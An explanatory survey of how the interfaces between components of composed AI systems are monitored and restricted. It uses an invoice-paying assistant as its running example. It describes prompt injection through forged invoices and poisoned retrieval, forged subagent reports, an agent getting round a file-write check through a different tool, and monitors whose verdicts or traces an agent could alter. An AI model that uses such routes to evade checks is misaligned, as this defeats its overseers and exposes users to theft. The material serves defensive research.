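# Auditing the interfaces between components in composed AI systems

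## What passes between the parts of a composed AI system

A composed AI system is software that joins several separately built or run parts, called components, usually with a language model at the centre. A component may be an encoder, which turns an image or a sound into numbers; a retriever, which fetches documents; a tool, such as a calculator or a payment service; or an agent, which is a language model that chooses its own next steps and acts through tools. Components pass data to one another at interfaces, and every interface has a format, such as a list of numbers, a page of text, or a form with named fields. The path across an interface is called a channel. Channels differ in how much data they can carry and whether people can read it.

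Auditing an interface means checking what crosses it. A monitor (a program, a model or a person) scores each item, and a monitor that can also block items is a gate. The approach appeals to engineers because the inside of a language model is hard to interpret, but whoever runs the system can copy what its components exchange. They can keep this in a trace, the ordered record of everything the components sent and did during one run. Research on these channels is fairly new. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) observed in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* that most earlier work on multi-model systems reported the accuracy, speed and cost of the whole system and overlooked the communication between models.

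### One invoice, five interfaces

Suppose an employee photographs a supplier's invoice and asks an AI office assistant to pay it. The assistant encodes the picture, retrieves the company's policy on that supplier, asks a subagent (a second agent that works on its behalf) to check the sum, calls a payment tool and saves a note to memory.

The picture crosses the first interface as numbers. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many researchers use as a reference design, the software resizes the picture to 336 × 336 pixels and the encoder produces a 24 × 24 grid of embeddings, as *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a text, image or sound. Here, each of the 576 embeddings represents one small square of the picture and, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), holds 1,024 numbers. A small network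 called the projector then converts each embedding into a longer list that the language model accepts. Engineers train the projector on captioned images until the language model can reproduce the captions. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the resulting "visual tokens" join the same sequence as the user's text, which the model reads as tokens that are each a word or part of one. No component has to write out the total due as text before the language model receives the visual tokens.

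*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes how a multimodal model processes its inputs as three functions. An encoder turns each input X into features, Z = E(X), a fusion step combines the features from all inputs into one joint representation, and an output step generates the answer from that representation. The later steps work only from Z, so an encoder's mistakes pass through to them, and they cannot check the features against the original input. Developers also tend to reuse encoders that others trained only on images, and their systems inherit the known weaknesses of those encoders.

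The supplier policy reaches the model as ordinary text, which a person could read in full. The retriever searches the company's files and returns the best matches, perhaps five passages of 100 words each, and the software pastes them into the model's input next to the employee's request.

Exchanges with the subagent are also mostly text, though the standards allow more. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide to the Agent2Agent protocol for delegating work between agents, lists text, raw bytes, a web address and structured data as possible message contents. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the assistant receives the finding that the sum is right but no information about the tools, memory or plan behind it. Such a report is often condensed from something longer, and condensing loses information. When He and colleagues sorted the errors of small models that summarised documents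 for larger ones, 36% of the faulty summaries contained a wrong answer, 33% contained no answer and 30% left out details that the answer needed. A summary that leaves out details can still look sound. The authorship of a report can also be uncertain. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had subagents forge a sender's name inside their own reports in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In one of them, nothing distinguished the forged label from a real one. The team did not measure whether the forgery changed what the receiving model did.

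Models send tools structured calls, but what they receive from tools is more varied. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, a call consists mainly of a tool's name and its arguments. The standard's example calls a tool named "search" with the single argument "otters", and a payment call would name a payee, an amount and a currency. Before any call, the model reads a plain-language description of the tool. The previous edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), specifies that the result may be text, an image, audio, a link or structured data. Models may also trust a tool's answer more than the same claim elsewhere. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, while a false date in a file changed no decision in 30 runs because the agents checked the computer's clock.

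The note to memory is a message from the assistant to a later run of itself. In all three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, text that an agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session, and a copy stayed in the saved transcript even after the file was deleted. A trace of a single run therefore shows only one end of this channel. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) also characterises systems of several agents by three features, namely memory, messages between agents and authority over tools. The layers of software and hardware beneath all five interfaces give an attacker further ways in.

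### How much each channel can carry

Engineers measure capacity in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. A format that allows N different messages can carry at most log₂ N bits. For a list of numbers, the ceiling is the count of numbers times the bits in each. For text, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, bound each token by the logarithm of the vocabulary: with 128,256 possible tokens, about 17 bits. Applied to the invoice, the arithmetic gives these ceilings:

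| What crosses | Format | Upper bound in bits | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resized photograph | 336 × 336 pixels, 3 colours, 8 bits each | 2.7 million | Yes, as a picture |
| Encoder output | 576 × 1,024 numbers of 16 bits | 9.4 million | No |
| Projector output | 576 × 4,096 numbers of 16 bits | 38 million | No |
| One visual token | 4,096 numbers of 16 bits | 65,536 | No |
| Five retrieved passages | 500 words, about 650 tokens of 17 bits | 11,000 | Yes |
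| An amount below €1 million, in cents | 100 million possible values | 27 | Yes |
| One choice out of four | 4 possible values | 2 | Yes |

Whether a channel is narrow thus depends on what it is compared with. Five passages are a narrow channel compared with the visual tokens, whose ceiling is about 3,400 times higher, but a very wide one compared with a choice among four options. The figures also vary with the design. The version of LLaVA in *X-LLaVA* uses lists of 5,120 numbers, which raises the projector's ceiling to 47 million bits. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) uses settings in which a single image yields 1,296 or as many as 2,880 visual tokens.

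All of these figures are upper limits, and real traffic is lower. The encoder and projector cannot add information about the invoice that the photograph lacks, so at most 2.7 million of the 38 million bits can come from the picture, which is still about 245 times the capacity of the five passages. For text, He and colleagues estimated how much information actually gets through by treating the summarising model as a noisy channel. They calculated the mutual information between a document and its summary, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Using the same format, a summariser with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as a model from the same family with 1.5 billion. A cap on message length therefore constrains a strong model less than a weak one.

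A narrow channel can be unreadable. Kuratov and colleagues left a language model unchanged and placed one list of numbers at the start of its input, where a single token would normally stand. For each text, they adjusted the list until the model reproduced the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B, whose lists hold 4,096 numbers, could reproduce 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. For random words, which the model could not guess from context, the figure was 792. One slot in the input held more than twice as much text as the five policy passages, but anyone inspecting it would have found only 4,096 numbers. The researchers set those numbers directly, whereas someone with only a camera can produce only the lists that an encoder and projector output. The experiment does not show how many of the lists that reproduce text are among them. Researchers call a channel that carries a model's internal numbers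 in place of text a latent channel.

A channel's capacity is a poor guide to how much damage a message sent through it can do. Two bits can select one of four actions, and if one of those actions is "pay", two bits are enough to lose the money. This is true even over a typed channel, which accepts only values of a fixed kind.

### Four conditions for a checkpoint

The standard test for a security checkpoint comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different clearances. Guards and locked rooms dealt with outsiders, but not with a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write and run programs on the same machine. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file, device or other program against a table of permissions. The panel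 required that the mechanism always be invoked, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured.

Anderson showed what the requirements exclude by applying them to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted the limit whenever the operating system worked on that program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and test teams had already broken into it several times. The panel put little faith in such teams as proof of safety, writing that when an attack team fails, the state of the system's security is still unknown.

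The same test is useful for agents. Its first requirement is a chokepoint, a place that all relevant influence must cross, so that one check there covers everything behind it. Li and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the permitted folder, but in all five runs with a real model the agent made the write through a different tool, which the check did not cover. Rules in a model's instructions do worse because they share the model's input with the data they should govern, and Li and colleagues judged that such rules fail all three requirements.

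AI systems add a fourth condition, which Anderson could largely take for granted. The checker must be able to interpret the actions it checks. It can determine whether a user may write to a file by looking it up in a table, but an agent's actions are often less clear. *Tether* (2026) points out that existing reference monitors for agents assume structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets, an assumption that fails when an agent types commands into a terminal. *Kairos* (2026) adds that permission often depends on where information came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can specify fully in advance. A monitor that can only release or refuse an action will then block legitimate work or let attacks through. In the invoice example, a simple program can confirm that the amount is a number and the payee is an account, but determining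 whether the account belongs to the supplier or to someone who altered the invoice requires information beyond those two fields.

An obvious remedy is to use a language model as the monitor. Li and colleagues tried two such monitors, which approved 44 of the 45 harmless actions that reached them and blocked the action in each of ten staged breakdowns. But both monitors read text that the monitored agent had written, and one stored its verdict in a file that the agent could change. The team did not test whether crafted text could get a harmful action approved. Using a language model improves the monitor's understanding but makes it easier to tamper with and harder to verify, and no design has yet fully avoided this trade-off.

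### Attacks and the measures researchers use

The most important attack here is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text or media in a system's input data as instructions. A forged invoice, for example, might include small print, addressed to AI assistants, that names a different account. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, place prompt injection in an old family of faults in which one channel carries both commands and data. Databases had the same fault until engineers began to set the structure of a query before inserting the user's input. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data in this way. Narisetty and colleagues trust the system's own instructions and, with some reservation, the user's direct request. They class retrieved documents, tool results, other agents'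 output and stored memory as untrusted. The reservation is needed because users can supply content that someone else wrote, as the employee did in good faith with the photograph of the invoice.

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, in coding tasks: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would have been about 99%, so some situations probably resisted repeated attacks much better than others. The rate also depends heavily on whether the attacks come from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, or from a fixed test set.

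A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. False positives add up over a run. If ten items cross interfaces while the assistant pays an invoice, a monitor with a 1% rate per item will flag nearly one harmless run in ten, assuming independent errors. The AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. However, a gate has to use a fixed threshold on traffic that differs from the test set. Narisetty and colleagues cite a detector that had an AUROC of 1.00 on standard tests but missed 69% of the attacks in another test.

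### Three views of the interfaces

Researchers and engineers draw three different conclusions from this. Some would put monitors where components meet and improve them as attacks change. Others would restrict what can cross the channels between components and where it may go, so that safety depends less on recognising an attack. A third group would test the assembled system from end to end or examine the numbers inside its components, rather than focus on the channels.

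The first disagreement is over whether a check can recognise an attack at all when the attacker adapts, and the answer may differ between a photograph, a policy document and a tool's reply. The second is over whether a few channels carry most of the risk, in which case good checks on those channels can prevent much of the harm, or whether agents influence each other along too many paths for that to work. It is also disputed whether harm is visible in a single message, since a fraudster can split one large invoice into several small ones that each look ordinary. Monitoring and restricting channels both assume that everything important passes through channels a monitor can read, which may not hold if components use latent channels. The last dispute is over how much delay, expense and blocked work the checks cause, and whether several checks together stop more attacks than one does or all miss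 the same attack.

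## The case for watching the channels

Most firms that use AI systems cannot inspect their inner workings. A firm that rents access to a language model receives neither its source code nor its weights, the numbers set by training, yet it may be held responsible for what the model does. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) cite a 2024 case that Air Canada lost over false statements by its chatbot. Such a firm does control the software that connects the components. It can replay the recorded traffic, test it against rules and change a rule overnight without retraining anything.

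A monitor at an interface can be useful even if it never recognises an attack. Nobody can read the small print of a forged invoice in the visual tokens, but for the forgery to work, the assistant has to call the payment tool with an account that appears in no supplier record. A check on that call can stop the theft even if the firm doesn't know which component the forger exploited or how.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, push the argument furthest, applying it to robots that can hurt people. They argue that safety training improves a model's typical behaviour but does not stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. They want monitors that share no parameters or training objectives with the model, and separate gates for plans and movements, so that engineers can test and replace each part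 on its own. In one example, a child walks towards a robot carrying a hot pan. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while still holding the pan. In their design, the monitor sets a keep-out zone of about a metre around the child, and the movement gate steers the robot around it. This is a position paper and reports no experiments. They also concede that monitors built on similar models may make the same mistakes as the robot, and that large monitors add delay.

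### The Singapore Consensus in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers would divide AI systems into more parts so that there are more interfaces to monitor. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) set out research priorities for AI safety after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. One priority was to design modular systems that are easy to monitor. If each part has a narrow task and no direct knowledge of the others, the system has more difficulty working out how people oversee it and planning around them. The information that passes between the parts also becomes easier to monitor. For example, a single model that reads, checks and pays an invoice may settle the supplier's identity in its internal computation, but a separate checker has to send its finding across an interface, where a monitor can compare it with the supplier file. Song and colleagues added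 that "limited empirical research has been conducted" on how well people can control different modular systems.

The monitoring section of the second edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) contains neither the proposal nor the caveat. It still recommends monitoring a system's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, and describes monitoring tools as nearly universal among the most advanced systems. It also warns that attackers can defeat monitors, and that training a system on a monitor's verdicts may make the monitor less reliable. The closest remaining idea is a line on building systems from smaller verified components, in a discussion of mathematical guarantees. A companion report on agents recommends that developers log every tool call with its parameters and output, and protect the logs against tampering.

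Logging what crosses an interface has become standard advice. The stronger claim that a divided system is easier to control still rests mainly on argument. Song and colleagues had little evidence for it in 2025, and the 2026 monitoring section adds none.

### How an interface audit works

An audit begins with instrumentation, which is code added to detect when one component passes something to another. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes A2E, a system that does this for nine agent harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and control loop. Each harness uses different names for its activities, so an adapter translates those names into a common vocabulary of agent runs, chains of steps, model calls, tool calls and skills.

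The next step is to record each activity as a span, an event with a start and an end. A2E records when each span started and ended, whether it succeeded, and which earlier span, its parent, triggered it. In the invoice example, the payment call's parent would be the model call that requested it, and that model call would sit under the assistant's whole run. An auditor can then trace the payment back to its origin. A flat list of log lines gives only the order of events, which is ambiguous when two subagents work at once.

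The third step is checking, in which a fixed rule or a model examines a single event, such as a payment above a limit, or a sequence of events. Depending on the result, the system lets the event pass, alerts someone, blocks the action or keeps the record for later review.

Wang and colleagues showed that such records can distinguish failures that look identical from outside. They gave the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, the same programming task in two harnesses, and both runs scored zero. In one, the agent made six calls to inspect the code and never tried to change it. In the other, it took 22 steps, repaired and installed the software and confirmed that the documented example worked, but ran out of time before the final tests. In the wider comparison, the same model succeeded in between 35% and 85% of tasks on τ-bench, a test of conversations that require tools, depending on the harness. They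 tested capability and did not measure whether an auditor could find an attack in the traces.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores each stage of a run by feeding the finished trace to ten modules, which rate such things as the plan, the choice of tools, the arguments in each call and whether the model's answer matches the tool's result. A further module identifies the stage at fault. Suppose the cheapest flight costs 5,000 rupees, but an attacker has altered the tool so that it returns 8,000, and the model repeats that figure. The answer is wrong, but the fault lies with the tool because the model reported its result accurately.

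The team ran five models once on each of nine tasks. Average scores ranged from 22.6 out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 95.1 for Claude Sonnet 5, but scores on individual tasks were more informative. GPT-5 averaged 80.6, with 90 or more on seven tasks but only 30 on each of the other two, which were an email containing hidden instructions and a jailbreak (a user's direct attempt to get past a model's safety rules).

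AgentAudit's verdicts warrant caution. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every run, including its own. On the email task it scored 91 and was labelled "unsafe compliance", which is supposed to mean that a model carried out a malicious instruction. Both leading models received the same label on a trip-planning control task that contained no attack. Nag and colleagues did not compare the stages they blamed with known causes. Several modules also need a stored correct answer, which an accounts department, unlike a benchmark, usually cannot supply.

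### No payment before a supplier match

Many important business rules concern the order of events. Alamdari and colleagues built TRAC to check such rules. A language model, the labeller, reads each step of the trace and decides which simple statements are true of it, such as "the supplier matches a record" or "a payment goes out". A small program then checks the order of those statements using linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time.

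The invoice rule "no payment before a supplier match" can be written in this notation as

(¬pay U match) ∨ □¬pay

The symbol ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and □ "always". The first half forbids payment until a match occurs. "Until" also requires the match to happen eventually, so the second half allows runs in which nobody pays at all. After each event, TRAC rewrites the rule to state what the rest of the run must still satisfy, which logicians call progression. An event complies with "¬pay U match" if it is a match, or if it is not a payment, in which case the same requirement carries over to the next event.

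| Event | Match? | Payment? | What remains of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the invoice | No | No | The whole rule | Undecided |
| The subagent confirms the sum | No | No | The whole rule | Undecided |
| *Either* a lookup finds the supplier | Yes | No | Nothing | Satisfied |
| *Or* the assistant calls the payment tool | No | Yes | A requirement that no future event can meet | Violated |

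The program makes no mistakes at this stage if the labels are right. Alamdari and colleagues compared it with the common alternative of giving a language model the whole log and asking it to find violations. The logs came from agents delivering parcels, cooking a meal and taking a temperature in three simulated environments. TRAC with a small model as labeller matched or beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty seems to be keeping track of the order of events.

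A second experiment supports that reading. The team asked models whether one event followed another in an artificial log. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart. The most advanced models handled this question but did worse on a rule with 16 branches.

The results have limits. The log test used 2025 models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and current models may do better. The labellers got more than a fifth of the labels wrong in the parcel environment. The team did not test attempts to deceive the labeller, and it took its correct answers from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels, so the test could not show whether a rule captures what its author meant.

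The invoice rule, as written, doesn't capture what its author meant. A match with one supplier satisfies it permanently, after which the assistant could pay anyone. A better rule allows a payment to an account only after a match for that same account. The monitor also needs a trustworthy source for the match, because someone forging an invoice could write on it that the supplier is verified. *Trident* (2026) describes a monitor that records which tool, record and field each value came from, and allows a payment only to an account taken from a trusted supplier record. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports a demonstration in which ordinary program code, rather than the model, determines whether an approval is valid. The monitor blocked an action when the approval was missing or out of date.

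Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five general rules of this kind on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. One rule required an approval before any payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In banking tasks they flagged 97.4% of the attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the payment rule flagged every payment.

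More specific rules, which checked where a payee's details had come from, separated attacks from ordinary work better. However, they relied on parts of the trace that an attacker could write to, and a single planted line kept a simple version from flagging 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have caught. Accepting a payee only from the lookup that had produced it stopped that attack without adding false alarms. Monitoring a trace therefore depends on protecting it from attackers.

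### During the run or afterwards

Alamdari and colleagues distinguish monitoring, which runs continuously and gives a verdict immediately, from auditing, which examines past behaviour. The same program can do both, because an auditor can feed a stored log to a monitor one event at a time. In practice, an auditor has more time and information. A gate on the payment tool must decide before the money leaves, whereas an auditor can wait to see whether the real supplier complains.

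There are also rules that a monitor can never declare broken. "Every valid invoice is eventually paid" is one, since an unpaid invoice may still be paid tomorrow. Adding a 30-day deadline makes the rule enforceable.

The need for speed limits what a live check can detect. *Cadence* (2026), which deals with coding agents, describes simple rules as fast and precise but says they miss errors that can only be found by reading natural language. A language model can find more of those errors, but it is slow, so some designs let the agent continue while the model reads, and serious harm may occur before it finishes. That risk may be acceptable for a draft email, but a bank transfer is hard to reverse and should probably be held until the check is complete.

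Warnings often come early enough to be useful. In the replay by Kekatos and colleagues, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. When the warning came early, the median lead was one tool call, which leaves time for an automatic block but hardly enough for a person to step in. To gain time, Alamdari and colleagues sampled what an agent might do over the next three steps and intervened if a violation looked likely. They did this by choosing among several alternative outputs, reminding the model of the rule, or switching to a more cautious model. At least one of these methods reduced violations for every model in every environment, without a significant loss in task performance.

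Unlike a live check, later review lets auditors ask new questions about old runs. A2E keeps its traces in a database, so an auditor who learns of a new kind of fraud can search last month's payments for it without running the agent again. AgentAudit also works only on finished runs, and Nag and colleagues leave live monitoring to future work. However, Bengio and colleagues point out in the companion report that logs may contain sensitive inputs and tool parameters, which makes them a target for attackers.

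### What the view has to show

Monitoring can do what its supporters claim only if attacks are recognisable at the channel. The results from replayed attacks are encouraging, but the test was easy. Across the 22 undefended models in AgentDojo's records, the general rules caught between 48% and 92% of successful attacks, but the designers of those attacks were trying to fool the agent and had no monitor to evade. An adaptive attacker would look for a way to make a harmful action satisfy all the rules, for example by altering the supplier record before the lookup.

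The agent must also be unable to bypass the channel. *guardscope* (2026) describes two Microsoft products that check tool traffic. Foundry applies its checks when an agent calls a tool and again when the tool responds, while Agent 365 sends calls for registered tool servers through a gateway. Such a gateway protects only what passes through it, as the bypassed file check in Gemini CLI showed. One remedy is to observe from outside the application. AgentSight, which *guardscope* also describes, matches a model's traffic with operating system events, which could reveal actions that bypassed the gateway.

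Finally, checking has to be practical, and false alarms may be a greater burden than computation. At the rate that Kekatos and colleagues found for banking, in an office with 100 legitimate payment tasks a day, the checks would stop about 79 or queue them for a person. They judged their general rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking runs. Traces that record approvals should reduce the false alarms, and the success of small labellers in TRAC suggests that the checks themselves need not take much computation. Checking would take even less work if a fast check could pass only doubtful items to a slower one, or if a few channels turned out to carry most of the risk.

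## The case for restricting the channels

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a monitor that catches 99% of attacks may still fail. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, is among those who would rather change the channel so that an attack cannot cross it, or can do little if it does. Databases are the usual precedent because, as Narisetty and colleagues note, the problem there was solved by changing the structure rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious queries.

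### From two models to a tracked plan

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant in two. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees text from outside. An isolated model reads the outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes requests and results between them. When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller stores the email under a name such as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1, the isolated model writes it, and the controller stores it as VAR2 and shows it to the user. *Twin Agent* (2026) expresses this separation as a function for choosing the next action, with the empty set where untrusted data would go.

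Willison allowed one exception, which lets the isolated model pass on a choice from a fixed set of categories if the software confirms that the choice is one of them. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, makes the assistant worse to use, and fails if a single mistake lets outside text reach the privileged model.

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a further weakness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans this correctly and leaves the isolated model to find the address. Someone who can write in the notes may get the isolated model to return a different address. The privileged model receives only a variable name, so it will send the document to that address, even though the plan itself hasn't changed.

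Their system, CaMeL, deals with this by tracking where each value came from. For the invoice, the privileged model would see only the employee's request and write a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
photo   = open_upload()
total   = ask_isolated_model("total due", photo, type=amount)
account = ask_isolated_model("account to pay", photo, type=account_number)
pay(account, total)
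```

A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program one line at a time. On the second and third lines, the isolated model reads the photograph and returns a value of the required type. The interpreter records that both values came from the photograph, an untrusted source. Before calling the payment tool, it checks this record against a policy, such as one that allows payments only to accounts the firm already trusts. If the account fails the check, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the employee to approve it.

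Narisetty and colleagues cite results that CaMeL's own designers reported on AgentDojo. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection within the range of threats the design covers succeeded against it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which limits the services a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email also permits emails containing stolen data, but CaMeL can check where the contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to analyse in advance which information can flow where, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language. The concern is practical, since CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks in their own system, in which an observer could infer private information from how the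 program ran even though no forbidden value had been sent.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin or secrecy and enforces rules on where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the secrecy label lists who may read it.

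The labels combine by fixed rules. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. A model's output inherits the labels of everything in its input, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced the output.

Before each tool call, FIDES applies policies based on two rules. An action with serious consequences must come from trusted data, and a message may go only to people who are allowed to read everything in it. The second rule limits the damage even when a prompt injection has succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues trace the first rule to Biba's 1977 integrity model, in which a program that reads untrusted data may no longer change trusted data.

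Applied strictly, these rules would soon leave an agent unable to act, since a single untrusted email in its input makes all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES therefore hides only the untrusted parts of a tool's result in variables and leaves the rest visible. If the agent needs information about a hidden part, it can ask an isolated model a question and specify the type of answer. Costa and colleagues rank the types by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. A yes or no carries one bit, so a policy may let it influence an action even though its source is untrusted. For example, an agent can ask whether an email contains a meeting request and, if it does, have the isolated model put the details in a variable that goes straight to the calendar.

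In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES without its policy checks, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the agent from opening the hidden variables. With the checks, none did. The ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks on average across the four simulated environments, and FIDES with its checks completed 50%. When Costa and colleagues imposed the same policies on the ordinary agent, it completed 42%, so the hidden variables recovered some of the tasks lost to the policies. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

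The absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly those fields that some attack in the benchmark uses, and no firm has such a list for its own data. The tested version also omitted enforced answer types, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the result provides little evidence about how well typed channels work.

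### Messages too small to hold a command

Jacob and colleagues used data types as the main defence in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025). They chose tasks in which the privileged agent must reason about untrusted data, so hiding the data in variables is not enough. In one, an online shopping agent searches a site, moves between pages and buys a suitable product. The agent could compare products by price and rating, which are both numbers, without reading any text the sellers wrote. For each task, the team built a conventional agent and a protected one, implementing only the parts of each that are difficult to secure.

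Suppose the firm in the invoice example has 40 suppliers, and a typed channel lets the isolated model return only an amount and a supplier code. The code carries at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, and an amount below €1 million, in cents, carries about 27. Together they hold less than two tokens of text. The small print that names a different account cannot pass through the channel, because no combination of amount and code can express it. The account number now comes from the supplier file, so an outsider's forged invoice can no longer send money to a new account.

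However, the channel still accepts 4 billion different messages, and a forger may be able to influence which one the isolated model sends. An invoice for €900 can become one for €9,000, or the payment can go to the wrong supplier. This is theft if the forger is one of the 40 suppliers or is working with one, and otherwise a mistaken payment that the firm has to recover. Comparing the message with the purchase order would catch many such cases, and is far easier than deciding whether a photograph contains an attack.

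*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), a catalogue of designs that gain security by limiting agents, includes an even narrower channel. As Willison describes it, a subagent reads each file and answers only yes or no when asked whether it is one of this month's invoices, and the files that get a yes go to the accounts department. An attacker can still get a forged invoice forwarded, but cannot use it to change the recipient.

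Typed channels may also prevent accidents, though the best-known figure for this is weak. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, credits typed interfaces with reducing failures at the boundaries between components by 92%. Paul and Nandy drew on 150 incidents and on faults they introduced into a six-component system. The slides do not give the number of incidents used to calculate the 92%, and elsewhere they define it as a reduction in failures that spread or go unnoticed. None of the incidents or introduced faults involved an attacker. A type check would probably have missed their main example, in which rebuilding a search index changed the scale of its embeddings, because the altered embeddings were still lists of numbers. The quality of the answers fell for 11 days before anyone noticed.

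### Answers written from claims

Retrieved documents are harder to reduce to a number or a code. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) addresses retrieval poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a searched collection to change the answer. It starts from the premise that a model may still use a document after recognising it as false. A model instructed to look for contradictions between documents still endorsed the attacker's claim on 24% of questions, compared with 34% without the instruction, even though its written reasoning had noted contradictions.

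In Cordon-MAS, the model that writes the answer never reads the retrieved documents. An extractor turns them into short claims with a source, so that "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes the entity "Coltsfoot", the relation "supports" and the object "sleep". An auditor then gives each claim a risk score:

R = I × (1 − S)

S is the share of claims about the same entity, taken from other documents, that agree with the claim being scored. I measures how much the answer would change without that claim. A claim with great influence and little support therefore scores high, and the auditor rejects any claim that scores above 0.65. A gate checks whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. If they are, the last model writes the answer from them alone.

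Across five sets of questions, Cordon-MAS reduced attack success from 27.5% to 2.1%, while the best competing defence left it at 14.3%. Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of ordinary questions and declined the rest. But its answers were right more often than the undefended system's, so it correctly answered about 49% of all questions, compared with 53% without the defence.

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) say in *TriShieldRAG* that the design itself rules out every attack that depends on the writer reading persuasive text. It does, but a short claim can be as false as a long document. When Yu and colleagues removed the auditor in a separate test, attack success rose from 6% to 41%. Much of the protection therefore comes from a monitor that judges content, which supporters of restriction had hoped to do without. Attackers can exploit the monitor's reliance on agreement. Planted documents that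 supported one another got through the whole system in 63.3% of attempts, and a different attack succeeded on 26% of questions about scientific claims. Results on the scientific claims also varied between samples, from 2.0% to 26.5%.

### Work that depends on outside text

Many useful tasks require an agent to act on what an outsider wrote. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depended on the data in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging program, but in only 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks. *Twin Agent* adds that designs that fix the plan in advance are less suited to long jobs such as software engineering, because the agent has to keep reading results and changing its approach.

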